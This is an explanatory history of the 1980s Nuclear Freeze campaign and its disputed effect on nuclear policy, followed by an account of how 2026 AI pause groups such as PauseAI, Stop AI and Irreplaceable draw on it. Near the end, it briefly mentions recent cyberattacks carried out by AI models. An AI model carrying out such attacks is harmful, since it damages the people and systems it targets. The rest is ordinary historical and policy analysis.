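# The 1980s Nuclear Freeze movement as a precedent for AI pause activism

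## What was the Nuclear Freeze, and how did it become a mass movement?

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, or the Freeze, was an American protest movement of the 1980s. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, under an agreement that each could verify. The campaign began with a four-page proposal in 1980. By the end of 1982, a freeze question had appeared on ballots covering about a third of the American electorate, and supporters had filled Central Park for what was then the largest political rally in the country's history. The two governments never negotiated the freeze the campaign wanted. In 2026, campaigners for a halt to the development of more capable AI systems began to present the Freeze as their model, and critics answered that it had failed or was a poor comparison.

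### The end of détente

For much of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union pursued détente, an easing of tensions that led to the first limits on their long-range missiles. By 1980, little of détente remained. President Jimmy Carter had submitted a second treaty, SALT II, to the Senate in 1979, but it met strong resistance, and he withdrew it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe. In response, NATO planned to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there. The United States was also developing the MX, a large land-based missile with ten warheads.

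The MX and several other new missiles on both sides were "counterforce" weapons, accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos. In January 1983, Princeton University researchers Feiveson and von Hippel explained in *The freeze and the counterforce race* that this accuracy was dangerous because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them on warning of an attack, or to strike first in a crisis. The warning time could be less than ten minutes.

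After Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he and his officials talked about nuclear war as something a country might fight. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), a review of Henry Maar's history of the movement, recounts some of their remarks. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told members of Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration during a conventional war in Europe. Reagan told reporters he could picture an exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons that stopped short of all-out war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 percent said the chances were "good" or "certain".

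### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal, was living in Stockholm in 1968 when she took temporary work as a typist at a new peace research institute. The material she typed made her change careers (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*). By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate in military policy at MIT and giving talks to peace groups.

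That December she spoke for ten minutes to about 600 activists at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear organization. She said the peace movement was small and weak, and its demands ranged from stopping one weapon to total disarmament. She argued that neither small nor utopian demands moved people, and that calls for the United States to disarm alone put them off. If all the groups united behind one moderate demand that also bound the Soviets, she said, they could build a national movement. She added that audiences who heard only about the horrors of nuclear war became hopeless, but the same fear might get them working if they had a concrete first step.

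Forsberg had already narrowed her own programme. The historian Lawrence Wittner records in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in mid-1979 she was proposing both a nuclear freeze and a "nonintervention regime", meaning an end to military intervention abroad. She dropped the second goal before the December speech. The groups in her audience were already campaigning for a halt to American production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She asked them to make that unilateral demand bilateral.

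Government officials had proposed freezes before Forsberg did. The United States proposed a partial one to Moscow in 1964, the Senate passed a freeze resolution in 1970, and according to the magazine Sojourners, the Republican senator Mark Hatfield introduced another in 1979. Forsberg instead wrote her proposal for people to take to their town councils and garden clubs.

In April 1980, Forsberg's think tank, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, issued the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" with three religious peace groups: the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. Its core is one short paragraph, which the Church of the Brethren's *A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1982) reproduces in full. In that paragraph, the four organizations asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a "mutual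 freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Forsberg described the freeze as an "essential verifiable first step" toward reducing the risk of war and shrinking arsenals.

The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter that sets out the case for and against, describes the proposal in more detail, drawing on the Call and a later article by Forsberg. Both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, exploding test devices, assembling warheads, and testing or building nuclear missiles. They could still maintain their existing weapons, replace worn-out missiles with others of the same type, and build new submarines as long as these carried existing missiles. Supporters suggested several ways to handle aircraft that can drop either conventional or nuclear bombs, but didn't settle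 on one.

The freeze proposal applied to both sides at once partly because of the politics of the December speech, since opponents could not easily dismiss a bilateral demand as surrender. The other reason was strategic. Forsberg held that the two arsenals were at parity, meaning roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads in total and many more long-range bombers. If she was right, stopping together would leave neither side behind. The Reagan administration denied that the arsenals were at parity, and much of the later argument in Congress depended on this question.

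The case for a total halt drew on the shortcomings of partial ones. Forsberg pointed out that the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests kept fallout out of milk, but testing moved underground and new bomb designs kept coming. SALT II would have capped numbers while both sides built the next generation of weapons under the caps. In a complete freeze, each ban would reinforce the others. Engineers could not take a new design very far without tests, and a ban on production would keep either side from stockpiling missiles to deploy as soon as it left the agreement. Forsberg (1982) also argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, published in *Scientific American*, that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. Supporters expected it to be quicker to negotiate as well, because diplomats would have fewer permitted activities to define. Critics thought this naive because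 negotiators would still have to define where repair ends and modernization begins, and the talks could take years while both sides went on building.

Forsberg also drew up a strategic plan for 1980 to 1984 with the peace activist George Sommaripa. The campaign would first win over the peace organizations and then seek the backing of major interest groups. Next, it would broadly educate the public, aiming at what Wittner calls "Middle America", and only then carry the issue into elections.

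### From three districts to a third of the electorate

The first vote came earlier than planned. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, was working at a peace centre in western Massachusetts. He recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that he and others began organizing a referendum there in January 1980, before the Call was published, and that they at first used the word "moratorium". According to Wittner, the national leaders were dismayed because losing the first vote could have doomed the idea. Kehler, Frances Crowe and other local organizers campaigned for the measure, and voters in three state senate districts approved it in November 1980, on the day Reagan won the presidency.

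Sources report that result with two figures that are easy to confuse: 59 percent of the vote (Cortright) and 59 of the 62 towns that voted (Wittner). Cortright adds that Reagan carried the same districts, which organizers elsewhere took as evidence that the freeze could win among people who did not oppose the new president.

In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University in Washington to found a national campaign. They tried hard to keep it respectable. East Coast peace groups offered to house the headquarters, but the organizers chose St. Louis instead. They chose Kehler as national coordinator. His record was hardly that of an average American, as Wittner says, but he was clean-cut and good at building consensus.

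The work was local and slow. Activists collected signatures and took resolutions to the bodies they already belonged to. In New England, they used town meetings, the annual assemblies where residents vote directly on local business. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the organizer Arnie Alpert recalled that 15 or 18 towns in Vermont and three in New Hampshire voted for the freeze in 1981. A year later, by Wittner's count, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it.

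National newspapers and television barely noticed the movement until early 1982, when Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey, both Massachusetts Democrats, announced a freeze resolution in Congress. Forsberg and Kehler brought a map of the United States to the press conference, with a dot for every major freeze centre, and reporters began asking about the dots. That year, Time reported that the St. Louis office put the number of volunteers at 20,000.

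Churches gave the campaign much of its standing. The National Council of Churches and most large Protestant denominations endorsed the freeze. Wittner lists the Roman Catholic Church among the supporters, but Cortright notes that the Catholic bishops never formally endorsed the proposition. In their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, they instead supported "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear systems, a position nearly identical to the freeze in substance and wording. Some endorsers wanted much more than a freeze. The Church of the Brethren, which holds that all war is sin, adopted the Call's paragraph in 1982 and in the same statement urged the United States to cut its nuclear stockpile unilaterally by a tenth. Pacifists could support Forsberg's moderate demand because she offered it as a first step.

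Twenty-five national labour unions endorsed the freeze, as did the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, which had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. Associations of nurses, school administrators and public health workers that had seldom if ever taken a position on defence also endorsed it. Meanwhile, Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists were teaching the public what nuclear weapons do, and people frightened by what they learned could sign a local freeze petition. In 1979 Forsberg had recommended pairing fear with a remedy in this way.

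On 12 June 1982 the movement held its largest demonstration, timed with the United Nations' second special session on disarmament in New York. Marchers went from the UN to a rally in Central Park under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Estimates of the crowd range from about 750,000, the figure the historian Bradford Martin prefers, to Wittner's "nearly a million" and Cortright's million. By any of these estimates, it was the largest political rally in American history up to then. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the UN.

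The ballots that autumn were a better test of opinion because they reached people who would never march. Wittner counts freeze measures in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. Wisconsin voted in September and the other states in November. The freeze won in nine of the ten states, losing only in Arizona, and in all but three of the localities. The National Academies' tally for November is smaller, with 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots, but the proportion is similar. The vote is often called a referendum of a third of the country, meaning that about a third of the electorate lived where the question was on the ballot, not that a third of Americans voted yes.

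None of these votes was binding. California's, for instance, authorized the governor to write to the president and other federal officials, urging the president to propose a freeze to Moscow. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), issued by the conservative Heritage Foundation the day after the vote, dismissed the results as a general wish for less nuclear danger, expressed through a yes-or-no question that left no room for concerns about Soviet compliance or American inferiority. This criticism has some merit, but support for the freeze was steady. Eleven polls over 1982 and 1983 found around 72 percent in favor and about 20 percent against.

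How much Reagan contributed to this growth is debatable. Forsberg maintained that the movement would have come even if Carter had been re-elected. The timing supports her view, since the Call and the Massachusetts vote both came before Reagan took office. She also thought that Reagan officials' remarks about surviving a nuclear war, which the public began to notice around the end of 1981, increased the alarm. The campaign grew sharply just after that.

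### The resolution in Congress

Until 1982 the Freeze campaign deliberately avoided Washington. It planned for local groups to approach their own representatives once they felt strong enough, and to leave legislation for later. Kennedy and Markey pursued legislation sooner, and according to Cortright the campaign had little choice but to go along. Some activists feared that politicians would support the idea only in words and that grassroots pressure would weaken.

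The resolution that Kennedy and Hatfield sponsored in the Senate on 10 March 1982 was already softer than the Call. It called for the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, and as a statement of congressional opinion it had no legal force. Reagan rejected it within the month, saying the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent. He backed a rival resolution that called for reductions first and a freeze afterwards. On 5 August the House chose between the two approaches, voting 204 to 202 to replace the freeze text with a substitute that the administration favoured. The White House had lobbied hard, and analysts had not expected the vote to be so close.

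The November elections strengthened the campaign. Its supporters claimed credit for a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats, but this is hard to believe as stated, since the Democrats gained about that many in total, in a year of deep recession. Reagan said that month that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. An FBI report, declassified in March 1983, found no Soviet control of it.

On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after opponents had spent weeks adding amendments. According to the National Academies' chapter, the amendments made the freeze one objective of arms talks already under way, subject to maintaining "essential equivalence" between the two arsenals. They also extended it to air defences against nuclear bombers, which Forsberg had deliberately left out. One amendment protected continued weapons research and "safety-related improvements".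 Another would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory, and each could cite parts of the text in support.

Three weeks later the House voted for the MX, a missile that the freeze would have banned. Some members had voted for both. Forsberg said this "tore up" the movement, because it showed activists how little the resolution had required of the members who voted for it.

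In the Republican-controlled Senate, Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a debt-ceiling bill. On 31 October 1983 senators voted 58 to 40 to table it, which kills a proposal without a direct vote on its merits. The amendment's sponsors had expected to lose and wanted every senator on record before an election year.

In response to the MX vote, delegates to the campaign's national conference that December decided to press Congress to use its control of spending. They wanted it to suspend funds for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Members of Congress could no longer support both the freeze and the MX. Many chose the MX, or at least did not choose the freeze, and the freeze lost supporters in Congress.

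### Decline

The Democratic Party adopted the freeze in its 1984 platform, and its presidential nominee, Walter Mondale, promised to pursue it. Reagan, who by then was also speaking of peace and negotiation, won in a landslide. Maar treats the defeat as "irreparable damage" to the freeze campaign. Cortright, who then ran the allied disarmament group SANE and so has a stake in the question, thinks this is overstated and notes that SANE's membership kept rising. Forsberg blamed the Democrats, saying that their leaders had endorsed the freeze while taking advice from arms-control experts who opposed it, and that voters heard no deep disagreement with Reagan on the subject.

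Press coverage began to fall sharply after 1983, before the election. The campaign had managed without reporters in 1981, when it consisted of local meetings, but it was now a national cause whose supporters expected to see it in the news. Forsberg insisted that the activity continued unreported. Her institute's directory listed 5,000 local peace groups in 1986, up from a few hundred in the late 1970s. The count shows that the groups survived, but it is weaker evidence of their strength, since by her own description each had ten or twenty members, and they had turned to school programmes and discussion circles.

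In 1987 the Freeze merged with SANE to form an organization later renamed Peace Action. That December Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20 and the Pershing II.

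## Did the Freeze change nuclear policy?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in the same year that the Freeze campaign merged into another organization, and historians still argue over whether the movement had anything to do with the treaty. They are often arguing about different things, because the Freeze could have influenced American policy without winning its demand or helping to end the arms race. It did not win its demand. There is good evidence that it affected what American officials said and what Congress would fund. The evidence that it helped to end the arms race is weaker, because that outcome depended so heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev.

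### The demand and the outcome

The two governments never negotiated the freeze that the Call proposed. This is what they did instead:

| Activity | 1980 to 1987 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Both countries tested underground, apart from a Soviet pause from August 1985 to February 1987 | The last Soviet test came in 1990 and the last American test in September 1992 |
| Production | Both built new warheads and missiles | The United States stopped building new warheads around 1990 |
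| Deployment | American cruise and Pershing II missiles began arriving in Europe in November 1983; the first MX missiles entered service in 1986 | The INF Treaty (1987) and START I (1991) cut the deployed forces |

World stockpiles also kept growing, from roughly 55,000 warheads in 1980 to an estimated 60,000 in 1983 and a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Nearly all of that growth was Soviet. The American total stayed near 23,000 because new warheads mostly replaced old ones.

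The large cuts came later. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. START I limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. In the last months of the Soviet Union, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev also made matching cuts in short-range weapons without a treaty. The Foreign Policy Association, an American educational group, estimates these cuts at roughly 90 percent. By 2024 the world had about 12,000 warheads.

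American nuclear testing ended when Congress cut off its funding in 1992. Cortright traces the method to the campaign's 1985 national conference, where activists proposed a "quick freeze" in which Congress would refuse to fund weapons development. Bush opposed the 1992 measure but signed it on 2 October as part of a larger spending bill. It began as a nine-month moratorium, and the United States has not tested since. This is the closest the movement came to winning part of its original demand, but it took twelve years, and Moscow had already stopped testing by then.

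Some of the movement's historians claim more than this record supports. Wittner writes that by the early 1990s the campaign "had succeeded in securing its objectives", but no agreement covered production, and the United States and Russia kept deploying new long-range missiles in the 1990s. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, Cortright credits the START treaty with cutting weapons by about 80 percent. That figure is close to the total fall in world stockpiles since 1986, from all causes, and is far more than START I required.

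### What changed in Washington

Officials changed their language first. In his early reports to Congress, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a nuclear force able to "prevail" in a conflict, as the sociologist David Meyer recalls in *How to Save the World*. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

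The timing alone proves little, but White House memos show how officials viewed the movement. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, an early paper by Maar, draws on memos in the Reagan Library. In April 1982, National Security Adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". That month another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the movement would be extremely hard to neutralize, and advised against deriding its supporters because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of the movement.

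By late May the White House had a public affairs group on nuclear issues under David Gergen, the communications director, and Robert McFarlane, a national security official. McFarlane later told Wittner that he had instructed an interdepartmental group, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Elizabeth Dole's office created a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" before that state's vote. When ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, staff circulated 26 ideas for responding to it.

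*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes the same White House effort but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Peterson thinks Reagan treated the Freeze as a domestic political problem and never seriously considered its proposal. Reagan's advisers tried to split the coalition by stressing abortion and school prayer to religious supporters. Meanwhile the arms build-up "continued unabated", under a plan to raise defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. Peterson faults Wittner for crediting the movement with ending the arms race, because he thinks it had no influence on policy in Reagan's second term.

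Most of the memos are about publicity, which fits Peterson's reading. They are strong evidence that the movement worried officials, and fairly strong evidence that it changed how officials talked. They provide much less evidence about weapons. Reagan's language also did not soften steadily. In March 1983, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he told a convention of evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze if only he could "freeze the Soviets' global desires".

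The scholars who argue for influence rely on different kinds of evidence:

- Wittner covers disarmament movements around the world and uses archives, memoirs and his own interviews. He argues that popular pressure was the main cause of nuclear restraint.
- Cortright writes partly from his experience of running SANE. His main point is about sequence: the administration moderated its language and opened talks before Gorbachev took power.
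- Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, compared several presidencies in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), and argues that protest made American governments readier to seek arms talks.
- Maar uses memos that officials wrote at the time, for each other, and argues that the Freeze changed the debate and then suffered from its own success.

Meyer regards officials' memoirs and interviews as poor evidence, because leaders rarely admit that protesters influenced them. By that reasoning, the admissions that exist deserve some weight. Gergen recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans. McFarlane feared it would lose the administration votes in Congress for new weapons.

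In December 1982 Congress held back production money for the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. Congress released money for the missile the following spring, but in 1985 it capped deployment at 50. Cortright credits the Campaign to Stop the MX, which ran alongside the Freeze, with helping to reduce the number from the 200 first planned. Part of that reduction came too early for the Freeze to have caused it, because Reagan had already halved the order to 100 in October 1981, when he abandoned a plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada.

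Members of Congress also pressed the White House to soften its position in arms talks. *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* reports that in the spring of 1982, talks on long-range weapons had not begun and Weinberger was hinting that they might start that summer. They opened at the end of June. Support for higher military spending also fell, from 61 percent in 1981 to 16 percent in 1985, according to a CBS/New York Times poll. Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* had helped to spread alarm about nuclear war, cites the poll in The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. The recession and the size of the increases Reagan had already won surely caused some of the decline.

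### Missile defence and co-optation

Meyer calls the results of antinuclear protest "modest wins", and he thinks such wins tend to end the protest that produced them. People march when they believe officials are handling a danger badly. Once officials reopen negotiations or start talking about peace, marching seems less urgent and the coalition loosens, even if the weapons remain. Arms control has often followed this pattern. For example, the 1963 test ban followed a large movement against testing, and the number of tests rose afterwards.

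Officials co-opt a movement when they take over its language or part of its programme in a way that weakens the movement. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, thought this had become politically impossible for the Reagan administration because it had attacked the freeze too openly.

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, soon known as Star Wars. He did not adopt the freeze, but he presented the new military programme as a way to fulfil the hope behind it, a world in which nuclear weapons no longer threatened anyone. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 recommending the technology partly as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. In *Conservative Digest*, Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted that missile defence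 would turn the freeze movement "inside out".

There is direct evidence that some of the people promoting missile defence wanted to undercut the Freeze. It is harder to establish whether Reagan did. Schell, who had good reason to be suspicious, thinks the wish to co-opt the movement and Reagan's desire to abolish nuclear weapons are both well documented. The effect of missile defence on the movement is also uncertain. Maar suggests that the campaign may have been unable to recover from it, but the House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan's missile defence speech, and polls in 1983 found as much support as in 1982. Maar adds that the Soviet Union also hurt the campaign that September by shooting down a Korean airliner.

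Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and campaigned against the arms race in the 1980s, said in activists' recollections published by ZNetwork that the Freeze's major effect "was to give us Star Wars". Forsberg thought the Democrats had co-opted the movement. She wanted to stop all the weapons, but the party's 1984 candidates offered to stop different ones, and Mondale endorsed the freeze without offering to stop any.

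Others on the left thought the campaign was futile from the start. Howard Lisnoff, who had canvassed for it in Rhode Island, wrote in CounterPunch that it "made no demands on power". He remembered a worker from a nuclear submarine yard happily signing his petition, because signing required no sacrifice. In a 1982 article reprinted by FoundSF, a San Francisco history archive, a radical critic complained of "a lot of worry about respectability". The 1983 votes in Congress support Lisnoff's point, since members could back the freeze and then fund the MX missile. But the White House memos disprove his claim that Reagan ignored the Freeze completely.

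### Would a freeze have prevented the cuts?

Conservative critics thought the Freeze would have done harm if it had won. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whose essays Partisan Review (1986) discussed, granted that its supporters' concern was laudable but called the freeze a sentiment rather than a plan. He argued that it would weaken deterrence and delay arms control. Its goal was real reductions, he wrote, but it "removes any leverage we might have to bring them about". The Soviet Union had already deployed its SS-20s, and if a freeze cancelled the American missiles meant to counter them, Moscow would have little reason to give anything up.

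A related argument was that a freeze would lock in Soviet gains. *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that it would "ratify" a decade-long shift in the balance and stop the replacement of large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones. Feiveson and von Hippel saw that accuracy as the main danger. Administration briefing charts in the Reagan Library showed 70 percent of Soviet warheads on launchers less than five years old, and warned that under a freeze much of the older American force would become obsolete while Soviet defences improved. Barlow's *A Freeze Makes No Sense*, written for the Heritage Foundation, argued that the Soviet Union already held critical advantages.

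The campaign's national committee replied in The Texas Observer (1982) with Forsberg's argument that the two arsenals were at parity. She added that the balance was stable because neither side could disarm the other in a first strike. Her argument is stronger for missiles than for bombers, because her proposal did not cover air defences, and ageing American bombers would have faced steadily better Soviet defences.

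The INF Treaty is the best evidence for Krauthammer's point about leverage. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the Pershing IIs out of Europe and left the SS-20s in place, whereas the treaty eliminated both. Freeze supporters always said that reductions would follow, but they could not say what would make Moscow agree. They had a fair objection that Reagan's route meant years of building before any cuts, and world stockpiles did keep rising until 1986. Leverage also cannot explain the timing, since Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived in November 1983.

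### Who ended the arms race?

In a presidential debate on 11 October 1992, George H. W. Bush said the United States would never have won the Cold War "if we'd gone for the nuclear-freeze crowd" (*Presidential Debate in St. Louis*, Public Papers of the Presidents). Four days later, he credited Reagan's policy of "peace through strength" and added, "It worked" (Commission on Presidential Debates transcript, 1992). Bush, who had signed the halt to nuclear testing nine days before the first debate, was running for re-election and offered no evidence beyond the order of events.

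Forsberg agreed that the arms race had helped ruin the Soviet economy, but she blamed decades of underinvestment in civilian industry. In her view, Gorbachev's initiatives were not a response to Reagan's build-up.

The timing suggests that Gorbachev mattered more than anyone in Washington. Reagan dealt with three Soviet leaders before him and signed no nuclear arms treaty with any of them. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he and Reagan signed one less than three years later. Wittner agrees that Gorbachev was important but argues that the movement influenced him, calling him a "movement convert" who often met Western activists and followed their advice on matters such as the 1985 testing pause. Gorbachev told the Washington Post in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organizations. In *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, Evangelista (2026)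 adds that Forsberg and European colleagues developed ideas about armies built only to defend territory, and that these ideas caught on in Moscow under Gorbachev.

This is reasonable evidence that Western activists and scientists influenced Gorbachev. It is weak evidence that the Freeze in particular did, because the Freeze was one group among many and Gorbachev had good reason to flatter Western audiences. Forsberg herself said only that a contribution "seems likely".

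Reagan's own views also make it harder to judge the Freeze's influence. Peterson notes that in 1945, as an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and that as president he believed a build-up could bring both sides to accept deep cuts. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear arsenals, but failed because Reagan would not accept limits on missile defence. Maar doubts that Reagan's private convictions explain much, since he left nuclear diplomacy largely to advisers who disliked arms control. According to his secretary of state, George Shultz, Reagan said in the fall of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He was thinking about public pressure, and his idea went far beyond what the Freeze had asked for.

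At *Confronting the Bomb*, a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, two commentators accepted that the movement had influence but thought Wittner overstated it. The historian David Patterson called the movement one of several important factors. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said officials had responded to it daily but had also worked to shape public opinion themselves. He gave the example of the "zero option", Reagan's November 1981 offer to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range missiles.

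In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes several officials who say they expected Moscow to refuse the zero option, Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel the deployment of new intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency called the offer "a formula for stalemate". Weinberger at first worried that the Soviets might accept. On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners reading "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Reagan later wrote that he made the proposal partly because thousands of Europeans were protesting.

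When Gorbachev accepted the elimination of these missiles, the administration could not easily reject its own proposal, which led to the INF Treaty. No other case links protest to a treaty so directly, but the protesters were mostly European. Reagan made his offer seven months before the Central Park rally, when few Americans had heard of the Freeze.

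## How do AI pause organizers use the Freeze?

Historians disagree about how much the Freeze achieved, but AI campaigners are mostly interested in how it grew. A graduate student's proposal reached a third of the American electorate in two and a half years, and some campaigners hope that a demand to stop AI development can spread as fast. One researcher examined the Freeze for this purpose in 2023, and a national campaign adopted the Freeze's name and imagery in the autumn of 2026.

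### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It campaigns internationally, and a separate organization, PauseAI US, works in the United States. In Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*, Meindertsma called for a global treaty to pause AI development "until we know how to retain control". Like Forsberg's proposal, the treaty would require governments to stop together. However, Meindertsma's pause could end with development resuming, while Forsberg wanted the halt to lead to smaller arsenals.

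PauseAI also resembles the Freeze in its care to look reasonable. In response to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI objected that it was "not anti-AI" and that the label misrepresented it. It does not allow direct action. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), two men who met through PauseAI wanted to use civil resistance, so they started another group, Stop AI. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

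Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies have their offices. Irreplaceable is newer and has broader aims. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labour unions launched it in August 2026. On its home page, it then promised Americans "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy, and "a slowdown". For the slowdown, Irreplaceable wanted Congress to pass legislation preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet.

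Other opponents have gone to court. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two other companies (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A court order would bind only those five companies, so it would be a much narrower freeze than PauseAI's treaty.

### Harrison's estimates and Lovely's lessons

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) responds to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had argued that societies never contain a general-purpose technology for long. Harrison thought electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons because individual tinkerers developed them, while a handful of very rich corporations are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He therefore chose six technologies with similar forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint: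 geo-engineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

He guessed that protest had added 20 to 40 percentage points to the probability of Reagan's change of course in the 1980s, and 5 to 15 points to the probability of the treaties that followed. If Reagan had a 50 percent chance of changing course without the protests, for example, the first estimate would mean that they raised it to between 70 and 90 percent.

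These numbers are rough. Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case, and he warned that he might have overlooked important factors. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He wrongly described the first outcome as Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'", though Reagan rejected the freeze throughout. Harrison's evidence is about Reagan's softer language and his 1983 remark to Shultz about eliminating nuclear weapons. Because Harrison picked cases in which protest might have mattered, his study cannot show how often protest fails. Still, he was right to give a much lower figure for the treaties than for the change in Reagan's position, because the evidence that the movement influenced the treaties is weaker.

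Harrison concluded that protesters can influence policy even on a technology that governments consider strategically important, but not that they were likely to win a pause. In a comment under *Efficacy of AI Activism*, evidently his, he noted that a pause had few allies among political elites. He thought protests were more likely, for now, to raise awareness and widen the range of policies politicians would consider.

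He also stressed "warning shots", events that show the public what a technology can do, and thought AI had not yet had one comparable to Hiroshima. Two years later Waging Nonviolence (2025) made a similar argument about "trigger events", adding that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Its example was the Chernobyl disaster, which mobilized the anti-nuclear movement. But Chernobyl happened in 1986, well after the Freeze had peaked, and the Freeze grew without any comparable disaster. By the autumn of 2026 AI campaigners could point to recent cyberattacks by AI models. Conley (2026), in *‘Hit the Brakes’*, reports that these attacks helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower progress, and the nonprofits' lawsuit also cites the danger of cyberattacks.

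The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues more directly for copying the Freeze in *Freeze AI!*, published in The Nation on 25 September. He describes an "Obsoleting Project" in which companies race to replace people with machines. He argues that opponents do not need a new way to stop it, because the Freeze has already shown how to build a mass movement.

Lovely draws his first lesson from the Freeze's demand, which was simple, ambitious and bilateral. It was easy to understand, and Lovely, following Maar, says it opened up a debate that technical experts had dominated. He also points to the early ballot in districts that Reagan carried, and to the breadth of the coalition, which included radical pacifists, retired admirals, labour unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. Again following Maar, he treats religious groups as the most significant backers. Reagan also frightened people,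 which helped the movement.

Lovely's points are all about how to gain support, and they are well founded, but whether that support would stop anything is a separate question.

### From "a slowdown" to "freeze"

By October, Irreplaceable was calling for a freeze instead of "a slowdown". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* opens with "FREEZE AI NOW!" and asks people to sign a petition and walk out on Tuesday 20 October. A freeze would stop far more development than the August demand, which was about preventing AI systems that pose existential risks and would have left most development alone.

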